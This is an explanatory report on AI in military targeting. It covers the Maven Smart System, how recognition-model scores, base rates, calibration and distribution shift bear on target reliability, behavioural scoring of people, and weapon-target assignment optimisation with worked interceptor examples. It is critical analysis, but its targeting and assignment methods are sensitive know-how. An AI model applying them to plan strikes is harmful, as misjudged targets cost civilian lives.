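# Machine learning and optimisation in military targeting: reliability, human review and accountability

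## How recognition models and optimisers work together in targeting

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, ranking the targets and matching each one to a weapon or other means. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders do this work, and several armed forces now hand parts of it to software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the United States' Maven Smart System. These systems differ considerably, but all gather and sort intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets.

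A recognition model is trained on labelled examples to detect and classify objects or people in sensor data, and it attaches a score to each result. An optimiser searches for the plan that best meets a stated objective within stated constraints. Its classic task in targeting is weapon-target assignment, which means dividing a limited number of weapons among the targets to get the greatest expected effect. The optimiser usually takes the recognition model's description of what is on the ground as its starting point.

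### The targeting cycle

American doctrine divides the pursuit of a newly found target into six steps, which airmen call the "kill chain". The table follows *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*.

| Step | What happens | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors, working to the commander's priorities, pick up something that may matter | A potential target for closer study |
| Fix | Staff turn further sensors on it to confirm what it is and where | An identified target, a position good enough for an attack, and an estimate of how long the chance will last |
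| Track | Sensors keep it in view; if they lose it, staff go back to fix or even to find | A continuous track and a firmer identification |
| Target | Staff check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the likely collateral damage, choose a means of attack and seek approval | An approved way of engaging the target |
| Engage | Staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator | The strike |
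| Assess | Sensors collect evidence of the effect | A judgement of whether the strike worked, and sometimes a recommendation to repeat it |

The "target" step can take the longest because it has to satisfy so many requirements. Staff can run steps at the same time to finish sooner. An armed drone that detects a target with its own sensors may complete "find" and "fix" almost at once, and approval may then be quick.

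Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know of early enough to include in a plan or in the air tasking order, the document that sets out a day's air missions. Dynamic targeting covers those that turn up too late for that, or whose status changes after the order has gone out. The two differ in the time available, and the Air Force warns against equating "deliberate" with fixed targets and "dynamic" with moving ones. Planning a day's air tasking order takes about 72 hours and, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, routinely involves hundreds of targets, whereas a dynamic target may have to go through the whole targeting sequence within minutes. The steps are essentially the same at either speed, but according to the doctrine, haste leaves less time to analyse which weapon suits the target and to study the threats to aircrew, and it raises the risk of collateral damage.

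All this takes place within a wider joint targeting cycle, which runs from the commander's objectives through target development and force assignment to assessment. The latest public edition of the doctrine on this cycle is the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the revision describes current practice, in which a human initiates actions, and future systems in which AI would initiate them and people would monitor them.

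Every attack, planned or improvised, is also subject to the law of armed conflict, which gives three duties to the people who plan and order it. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Each duty requires a judgement about a particular attack at a particular time. A label such as "truck" is relevant to distinction but does not settle it, because a truck's status depends on who is using it and for what. The label also gives no information about the people nearby.

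### Decision support and weapons

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Armed forces and others have used such systems since the 1970s, at first as hand-built decision trees, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues describe in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Machine learning has since let developers replace many hand-written rules with patterns drawn from data.

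Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe six functions of current decision-support software. It takes in all kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's role, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that follow a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many users, and connects directly to other military systems. Its support can therefore continue well after a decision. For example, once a person has approved a strike, the Army's version of Maven passes the target data and the fire order to an artillery unit without anyone retyping them.

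*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, defines separate terms for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is still autonomous if a supervisor can stop it.

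The semi-autonomous category is broad enough to include weapons that find, track and identify possible targets and draw the operator's attention to them, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection. The operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a group, but choosing a model of tank does not count as selecting a group. The definition requires the operator to make the selection, but it does not set how long or how closely the operator must look before doing so.

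The same hardware can count as autonomous or not, depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission under human supervision, but in the field they wait for an operator's decision before each attack. A decision support system need not contain a weapon, but it influences which targets a weapon's operator is likely to select.

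### One candidate target, from sensor to assessment

In an invented example, a satellite photographs an industrial district, and a recognition model draws sixty boxes on the image. One surrounds a long vehicle beside a warehouse, which the model labels "rocket launcher" with a score of 0.82. The detection stage passes on the box, label, score, coordinates and time.

In the next step, fusion, software and analysts combine the detection with other intelligence. A radio intercept from the previous evening places a military unit within 500 metres. According to an older report, a haulage firm rents the warehouse. The software and analysts pass on a single record with these items attached, including evidence both for and against the vehicle being military.

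An analyst or a rule in the software then nominates the record for further assessment. The record has so far described a place, and nominating it proposes that place as a possible target for attack. The nomination is an entry in a list, with an identity, a location and a reason. Wood and colleagues treat intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses of decision support, each with its own difficulties.

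The next step ranks that entry against, say, forty others to produce an ordered list of targets. This one comes seventh because the commander's guidance gives rocket launchers a high priority. If the recognition model had labelled it a crane lorry, it would not be on the list.

At the matching stage, an algorithm compares the list with the aircraft and artillery within reach and proposes a pairing for each target. A simple version takes one target at a time and ranks the options for it. A full optimiser considers all forty-one targets together and may assign the launcher its second-best option because the best one is more useful against another target. Both versions produce a recommended means of attack for each target, along with alternatives.

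A person then reviews the recommendation. The "target" step also includes checks against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, a collateral damage estimate and legal advice. If the reviewer approves the strike, the software can send the resulting order to the unit. After the strike, an analyst examines new images and concludes that the target can be removed from the list, that it should be attacked again, or that the result is still unclear. If the analyst checks only whether the vehicle was destroyed, the assessment will not reveal that it was a crane lorry mistaken for a target.

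### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Maven offers the fullest public record of such a pipeline, and it grew out of a shortage of analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In April 2017 the deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, set up the Maven team to bring machine learning into operations. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran its daily work. The project began by labelling drone imagery. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner soon afterwards.

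Cukor's aim went beyond labelling. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book on the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that he wanted to send intelligence straight to the people who run operations. This led to the Maven Smart System, a platform that displays the results of recognition models beside other data and lets users act on them. "Maven" alone means the wider programme, which also produces those models.

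The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters, according to the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025). The corps' first experiment with the software, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 Maven had become central to its targeting. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) attributes much of the progress to a repeated 90-day cycle in which soldiers tried the software in an exercise and developers then changed it.

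Maven has grown quickly since then. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget. All US combatant commands now use it, and Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* describes its spread into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Poland signed a contract for the system in November, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026).

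Users see a map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to Manson's book, as cited by CSIS. The sources relevant to a strike can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Recognition models find possible targets in live satellite or drone feeds and mark each with a yellow box, and analysts can confirm or reject the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby strike assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

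CSIS also describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks candidate assets for a given strike. This is the nearest thing to an optimiser in the public record of Maven. Public sources do not explain how it works, including what it maximises, how much weight it gives to speed, whether expected harm to civilians enters the ranking, and whether it plans across many targets or only sorts the options for one. Probasco considered the details of the system inappropriate to publish while it was in operational use. For the larger problem of allocating aircraft across a whole day's missions, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose algorithms like those that parcel companies use to schedule deliveries. They present this as a tool still to be built.

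Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language, came later. Palantir supplies them to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Palantir's documents list a tool for analysing uploaded files, interactive assistants with access to an organisation's data, and a way to build new functions without writing code. Another feature helps staff apply the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts develop courses of action. Helping to develop courses of action brings a language model close to target nomination. These functions have run on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which is now in dispute with the Pentagon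 over limits on the model's use.

### What the record supports

The general design of Maven is well documented. Officials have demonstrated it in public, and Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Much of the finer detail is less well supported. CSIS based its account of the language-model tools largely on unpublished Palantir documents, which outsiders cannot check. Palantir's assurance that its software makes no lethal decisions, and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, is also a company's description of its own product. It agrees with the Pentagon's public position, but neither statement shows how much checking an approval involves. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny.

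Even the user counts for Maven differ in whether they rely on the vendor's claims. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS later estimated about 80,000 by applying Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, has since reported a figure above 100,000 from a Pentagon official, who speaks for the customer rather than the vendor.

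Claims about speed need more care because they are the usual argument for adopting these systems. The best known comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reported that the corps, using Maven, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely regarded as the most efficient in American military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the result to 2022, while CSIS ties it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

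A hundredfold cut in staff is striking even allowing for generous counting, but the corps achieved it in exercises, which build up from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and the comparison is with a real war. The comparison covers staff and output but not the rate of false positives, which are things the system wrongly flags as lawful targets, so it cannot show whether the smaller cell made more or fewer mistakes than the larger one. Army leaders hope to go further and reach a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If all 20 people in such a cell did nothing but decide, and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

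CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as it thinks were possible before the system existed. Manson told Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Her caution seems right. Air Force doctrine calls for targeting to begin well before hostilities, so a first day's strikes can draw on lists that staff prepared over months, and the total also depends on how many aircraft and munitions are in place. Central Command does say that AI tools have cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. An anonymous official told Manson that language models add a fivefold gain in targeting speed to the tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour. It infers this from the fact that people validate the labels,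 but it cites no error rates, which an evaluator would need.

### Changing errors and divided responsibility

When a system is built as a chain of stages, errors change as they pass along it, a problem that no stage shows on its own. If the vehicle in the invented case is in fact a crane lorry, the recognition model's mistake is at first only a wrong label on a bounding box. Ranking then places the lorry seventh on a list, ahead of thirty-four other nominations, and matching assigns it an aircraft that some real target does not get. The reviewer sees a recommendation with a time to strike and several alternatives, and may no longer see the score of 0.82. Errors can also begin outside the software. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and because its developers were at hand, they could work with them to improve it.

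The other problem is that responsibility is spread across many people and suppliers. According to Probasco's interviews, at least 21 companies, and possibly as many as 70, helped develop Maven for Scarlet Dragon. A contractor, ECS Federal, brought firms in and dropped them as needs changed. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced recognition models, Palantir integrated the platform, and Anthropic supplied the language model. In March 2026 Feinberg ordered that oversight be transferred to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

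A joint commander can delegate the authority to engage urgent targets to the air commander, who can pass it to the director of an operations centre. The Air Force calls targeting a command function that requires the commander's oversight. Yet the people who know why a model drew a box around a particular object may work for a company that left the project a year before the strike.

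## Judging what a recognition model's score means

The vehicle in the invented example carried the label "rocket launcher" and a score of 0.82. That score means an 82% chance that the vehicle is a launcher only under conditions that an evaluator has to check. Even if those conditions hold, it does not follow that there is an 82% chance that the vehicle is a proper target.

### From image to flag

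A digital image is a grid of numbers recording brightness or colour. A typical detector passes this grid through many layers of small filters. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a cab or a row of wheels. The detector then proposes regions that may contain an object. For each region, it computes one raw number for each class it was trained to recognise, plus one for "background".

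A standard formula called softmax converts the raw numbers into scores that add up to 1. It raises the constant e to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the raw numbers are 3.0 for "rocket launcher", 1.2 for "lorry" and 0 for "background", the scores are about 0.82, 0.14 and 0.04. The detector puts the top label and its score on a box, and a clean-up step deletes boxes that largely duplicate a higher-scoring one.

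In training, developers adjust the filters until labelled examples get high scores for the right class. This training does not guarantee that 82 of every 100 boxes with a score of 0.82 contain a launcher. The formula also divides the total score among only the classes on the developers' list. If that list leaves out crane lorries, the formula divides the total for a crane lorry among the other classes.

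The system then flags any vehicle whose score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 it flags the vehicle, but with 0.9 it does not, and analysts may never see it. Lowering the threshold catches more real launchers but also flags more lorries. Whoever sets it decides how to balance missed launchers against wrongly flagged lorries, and may do so months before anyone considers a particular attack.

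Misses have different causes in people and in detectors. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), a study of people and a detector searching images for armed individuals, separates targets that a person never looked at from targets that the person saw but mistook for friends. A detector processes the whole image, so the study treats a bounding box that scores below the threshold as the equivalent of a person not looking. If the threshold is 0.7, the analyst's screen shows no box for a launcher that scored 0.69, just as it shows none for a launcher that the model did not pick up at all.

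### The confusion matrix and the base rate

An evaluator who knows what each vehicle is can sort the model's results into a confusion matrix, a table that compares what the model flagged with what was there. Suppose a model scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military, and assume for now that every military vehicle is a lawful target and no civilian vehicle is.

| | Military vehicle | Civilian vehicle |
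|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 495 (false positives) |
| Not flagged | 10 (misses) | 9,405 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of military vehicles that the model flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are military. Of the 585 vehicles the model flagged, 90 were military, so its precision is about 15%, and roughly 17 of every 20 flagged vehicles were civilian.

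If 1% of the vehicles scanned are military, a model with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate will flag more civilian vehicles than military ones. There are 99 civilian vehicles for each military one, so 5% of the civilian vehicles is more than 90% of the military ones. Precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are military, equals sb / (sb + f(1 − b)), where s is the sensitivity, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate, meaning the share of military vehicles among all those scanned.

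The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. This model classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so it is about 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% helps a great deal, but it matters how the developers achieve it:

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
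| Original model | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Same model, higher threshold | 60% | 0.5% | 60 | about 50 | 55% |
| Better model | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |

The 60% in the middle row is invented, but a drop in sensitivity like this is typical when a threshold is raised. A vendor who quotes a low false-positive rate alongside a high sensitivity should show that both come from the same threshold.

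The base rate can also raise a model's precision. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss an argument Manson heard for accepting weaker recognition in a war at sea. The argument was that commercial ships would have had time to leave, so nearly every vessel left in a given stretch of water would be hostile. If 80 of 100 vessels there are hostile, the original model correctly flags 72 and wrongly flags one, a precision of almost 99%. That figure depends on the assumption that civilians have left, and the same model with the same settings would be much less precise if fishing crews stayed.

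Calculating a false-positive rate requires knowing how many places could have held a vehicle but did not. Detectors in real use scan landscapes, where an image has no definite number of such places, so the 2019 search study counts false alarms per image instead. The significance of that figure depends on how many images are scanned. At one false alarm in every 20 images, a detector would produce 500 over 10,000 images.

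### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the detections it scores near 0.8 are correct. To check this, an evaluator takes detections with known answers, sorts them into bins by score, and compares the average score in each bin with the share that were right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. Points on the diagonal show good calibration, and points below it show overconfidence.

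Expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and record, weighted by how many detections fall in each bin. Here are invented results for 1,000 detections:

| Score range | Detections | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 500 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

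The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. If the threshold is 0.9, however, every flag comes from the bottom row, where the scores exceed the model's actual accuracy by 20 percentage points. An evaluator should therefore ask for the whole diagram and look first at the part above the threshold. The calibration error also depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. It covers only the boxes the model drew, so it leaves out any launcher the model missed.

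A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A model that gave each of the 10,000 vehicles a score of 0.01 for "military" would be perfectly calibrated, because 1% of them are military, but it would not help anyone find those vehicles.

Developers can often correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores against labelled examples that they kept out of training. The correction is reliable only for data that resemble those examples.

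### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In the white paper *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) point out that a war changes the environment a system was trained for, and that the change grows as the war goes on. They also describe the usual way of testing, in which data scientists randomly split one dataset into training and test sets. Because a random split makes the two sets alike, the test cannot show how well the model performs on different data.

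Very high scores should therefore be read with caution. Inkstick reports on a classifier of military vehicles that reached 98.83% accuracy. Its confusion matrix shows that nearly all the errors were between similar-looking assault and transport helicopters. But a decision tree, a much simpler method that is usually weak on images, reached 90.12% in the same comparison. This suggests the pictures were fairly easy to tell apart, and pictures from a battlefield may not be.

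Calibration can fail even if every vehicle looks just as it did in training. Suppose the score of 0.82 was well calibrated on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers. A probability of 0.82 corresponds to odds of about 4.6 to 1. Since launchers and other vehicles were equally common in that set, a launcher is about 4.6 times as likely as another vehicle to get this score. In a district where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies these by 4.6, which gives odds of about 0.046 to 1. The probability that the vehicle is a launcher is therefore about 4%, although the model still gives it a score of 0.82.

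An analyst who knows the local base rate can adjust a model's score for it with simple arithmetic. In a war zone, analysts usually have to guess the base rate, and it changes when a unit moves in or out.

Changes in appearance are harder to handle because no formula corrects for them. Snow, foliage or a new camera angle can alter the model's raw outputs in any direction, and softmax will still turn them into scores that add up to 1. An unfamiliar object can therefore receive a high score. Evaluators need labelled images from the new conditions to find out how far off the scores are.

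Maven's developers ran into this problem in Ukraine. Bateman and Manson's conversation, published as a machine-made transcript, describes the targeting cell that US European Command set up after Russia's invasion in February 2022. Its models were not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The staff gathered more satellite imagery, pressed their suppliers for better algorithms and had models retrained overnight, partly on images of the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. The models then began to find things. The episode shows that developers can adapt models to a shift quickly when they notice it and have fresh examples. The column was an unusually good source of examples because it was large, in the open and plainly military.

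A later attempt, to adapt Maven algorithms from detecting objects such as tanks in satellite images to recognising Chinese warships from drones, was less successful. According to Bateman and Manson, the Pentagon had collected a huge amount of data from the region, yet by the summer of 2025 the algorithms could only sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson also blames late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so distribution shift explains only part of the trouble.

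The size of a training set is a poor guide to how well it covers changes in conditions such as season, place and sensor. A South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, reportedly uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that 800,000 frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of video. They accept that the developers probably chose the frames with care, but an evaluator would still learn more from a list of the conditions covered than from the number of frames.

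The meaning of a label can also go out of date. Colijn and Podar give the examples of new uniforms and changed legal definitions. If a force changes its uniform, training on new pictures will help. If the definition of the class has changed, developers have to relabel the old pictures too, or the model will keep learning the old definition.

### The published figures for Maven

The few public accuracy figures for Maven measure different things. The earliest appears in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which repeats a Defense One report that the first algorithm, sent to the Middle East in December 2017, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes worse results from early use in Somalia. Special operators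 there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. An algorithm later spotted a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, but more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

These two accounts could both be right, even setting aside that they concern different places. Suppose drone video shows 1,000 objects, of which 100 are people and 900 are shrubs, animals and shadows. A model that classifies 80% of each group correctly is 80% accurate. It flags 80 people and 180 other things, so about 69% of its flags are wrong. The first figure would describe the model's accuracy, and the second its precision.

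In the best-known comparison, from press reports in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. As worded, this is closest to sensitivity, the share of real objects correctly identified, and it does not include the number of false flags. For the 10,000 vehicles above, a model with 60% sensitivity would have a precision of 86% if its false-positive rate were 0.1%, but only 11% if the rate were 5%. The published 60% is consistent with both models, although a commander would want to use only the first.

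Human accuracy also needs careful reading. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a book on machine learning, warns against treating it as a fixed quantity, since it depends on who takes the test and how. In one early case, three experiments on the same set of handwritten digits put human error at 2.5%, 1.51% and 2.37%. Whether people or machines score higher can also depend on the task. In *Overhead MNIST* (2021), a small model scored 96.4% on tiny satellite pictures of objects such as helicopters and parking lots, while a human labeller scored 93.86%. Such small pictures leave out the surroundings that an experienced analyst would use, so the result does not contradict the Maven comparison, but it is a reason not to quote 60 against 84 as a general verdict on people or machines.

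A force also can't decide whether to use the model from the two percentages alone. CSIS cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. A model that finds 60% of objects in images nobody would otherwise open is still useful if analysts can handle its false flags.

Maven's accuracy reportedly fell below 30% in poor conditions. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* links the drop to deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as further obstacles. It is a reposted article and so a weak source. Other press coverage reported that the training data leaned towards deserts and that the success rate fell elsewhere. The accounts agree that performance depends heavily on the surroundings, as expected under distribution shift, but they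 do not support a precise figure for any one terrain.

These numbers are more than two years old, and developers have retrained the models since. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts", but gives no detection rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Al-Monitor (2026) asked how Maven had performed in the war with Iran. We therefore can't assume that the 60% still holds or that it has improved by any particular amount.

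Research on outcomes has not filled the gap. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept into the early use of military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose when the technology arrived and found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. This seriously challenges claims that recognition models make strikes more precise. But civilian harm also depends on how many strikes commanders order and under what rules, so the finding does not measure the models' performance, and the rise alone does not show that the software caused it.

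### Object class, legal status and time

The discussion so far has treated every military vehicle as a lawful target, but in law the two categories only overlap. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A marked military ambulance is a military vehicle but is normally protected from attack, while a civilian lorry can become a lawful target through its use.

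A recognition model's confusion matrix does not show whether a vehicle may lawfully be attacked. If the model flags a military ambulance as "military vehicle", the evaluator records a true positive, but for targeting it is a false positive because the law protects medical vehicles. The model's measured precision may therefore be much higher than the share of flagged vehicles that could lawfully be attacked. Adding more pictures of vehicles will not close this gap.

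*AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a review written in September 2024, lists detecting objects and assessing the lawfulness of potential targets as separate tasks that military forces can use such software for. Developers could try to automate the second task by training a model on lawyers' past decisions. Its score would estimate how likely those lawyers were to approve a similar file. That would not be a judgement of the attack under review, and the file might omit relevant facts, such as a family having recently moved in next door.

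A score can also mislead because it stays the same in the database after the scene in the image has changed. If the 0.82 is well calibrated and one launcher in four moves within a day, the chance that a launcher is still beside the warehouse the next day is 0.82 × 0.75, or about 0.62. The use of a building can change too. The school that a US missile hit in Minab, Iran, had stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A model can correctly recognise a building in an old image, but its score won't show that the building has since become a school.

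### Scoring people by their behaviour

Some systems score people using records of their behaviour. Skynet, a programme of the US National Security Agency, reportedly collected phone metadata (records of calls and locations) from Pakistan's mobile network and used machine learning to look for couriers working for terrorist groups. It gave each person a score, with a high score marking a suspected courier. According to the 2024 review, such scores informed drone strikes and other operations, though they were probably only one part of identifying a target. Israel's Lavender is a similar system, which Wood and colleagues describe as ranking people by signals such as messaging metadata and frequent changes of residence.

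The base rate is a greater obstacle here than it is with vehicles. Suppose 100 of a million phone users are couriers, and a model has 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a fiftieth of the rate in the first vehicle example. The model would flag 90 couriers and about 1,000 other people, a precision of roughly 8%.

An evaluator would also struggle to establish those rates. To test a vehicle detector, developers can park a known launcher in a field and photograph it in every season, but they cannot stage membership of an armed group. The "correct" answers in the test data come from earlier intelligence judgements. If analysts wrongly marked a shopkeeper as a courier because of the people he called, a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct. High agreement with the labels therefore shows only that the model matches the analysts' judgements, which may be wrong.

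Checking only the people with high scores may help investigators estimate precision, but they cannot estimate sensitivity because they learn nothing about couriers among the low scorers. If a population of a million contains a hundred couriers or fewer, a random sample of the low scorers would have to be very large to be likely to include even one.

The behaviour is more ambiguous than the shape of a launcher. A person may change address often to avoid capture, or because bombing has destroyed one home after another. As a war displaces more families, more civilians fit the pattern. This is another case of distribution shift, and the fighting that the model supports may cause it.

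Legal status is less stable for people than for equipment. A civilian loses protection from attack only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and a score built from months of calls and movements doesn't show what the person is doing at the moment of the strike. Contacts are weak evidence even of past conduct, since a fighter's brother, doctor and landlord all appear in his phone records. After a strike, wreckage may show whether a vehicle was a launcher, but there may be nothing comparable to examine when the target was a person. If his file also holds little beyond the score, an investigator has no independent evidence to check it against.

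## Judging what the optimiser is asked to do

The label "optimal" on an optimiser's plan means only that no other permitted plan scored better with the numbers supplied. Whether the plan is sensible or lawful depends on the objective, the constraints and the inputs, and people choose most of these before the search starts.

### The assignment formula

Most published work on weapon-target assignment concerns air and missile defence, where the weapons are interceptors and the targets are incoming missiles or aircraft. The same formula covers strikes on the ground. In the standard version, which Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003) set out in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, the task is to

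minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

while keeping Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Wᵢ for every weapon type i, with every xᵢⱼ a whole number of zero or more.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Vⱼ | Value of target j | Staff, or a rule that staff approved, based for example on the type of target and its likely point of impact |
| pᵢⱼ | Chance that one weapon of type i destroys target j | Tests, official manuals, simulations or a learned model |
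| Wᵢ | Number of weapons of type i available | Stock and status reports |
| xᵢⱼ | Number of weapons of type i sent at target j | The optimiser chooses it |

The chance that one weapon fails is 1 − pᵢⱼ. Multiplying these chances for all the weapons sent at a target (Π) gives the chance that the target survives. Multiplying that chance by the target's value and adding the results for all targets (Σ) gives the expected surviving value, which the optimiser is set to minimise.

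The success chances deserve as much attention as the values. *Advanced Input Generating Algorithm for Effect-Based Weapon-Target Pairing Optimization* (2012) describes deriving such inputs from the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manual, the American reference on weapon effects. A newer approach is to predict them with machine learning. OptTek's *MDA* describes the vendor's own proof of concept for missile defence, in which models trained on simulated battles estimate the success chances and an optimiser then recommends assignments. Even if the optimiser finds the best plan for those estimates, the estimates may be wrong.

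### Three missiles and four interceptors

Suppose a defender is tracking three incoming missiles, A, B and C, with values of 10, 6 and 4. The defender has four identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. If the defender fires none of them, the surviving value is 20. The first interceptor sent at A removes 10 × 0.7 = 7.0 on average. A second one sent at A helps only if the first misses, so it removes 0.3 × 7.0 = 2.1 on average.

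| Missile | Gain from first interceptor | From second | From third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 10) | 7.0 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| B (value 6) | 4.2 | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| C (value 4) | 2.8 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

A greedy method takes the largest remaining gain at each step. Here the gains are 7.0, 4.2, 2.8 and 2.1, which puts two interceptors on A and one each on B and C. The gains total 16.1, so the expected surviving value is 3.9.

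In *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, Hosein and Athans (1990) prove that the greedy method is optimal for problems of this kind. Each extra interceptor on a missile adds less benefit than the one before, so taking the largest gain now never blocks a larger one later. An exact algorithm for identical weapons existed by 1959, when denBroeder, Ellison and Emerling published *On Optimum Target Assignments*.

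The greedy method can fail badly when the interceptors differ. Suppose interceptor X has a 0.9 chance of stopping a missile worth 10 and a 0.8 chance of stopping one worth 9, while interceptor Y's chances are 0.8 and 0.1. The greedy method assigns X to the first missile for an expected gain of 9.0. Y can then add at most 0.9, for a total of 9.9. Assigning X to the second missile and Y to the first gains 7.2 and 8.0, for a total of 15.2.

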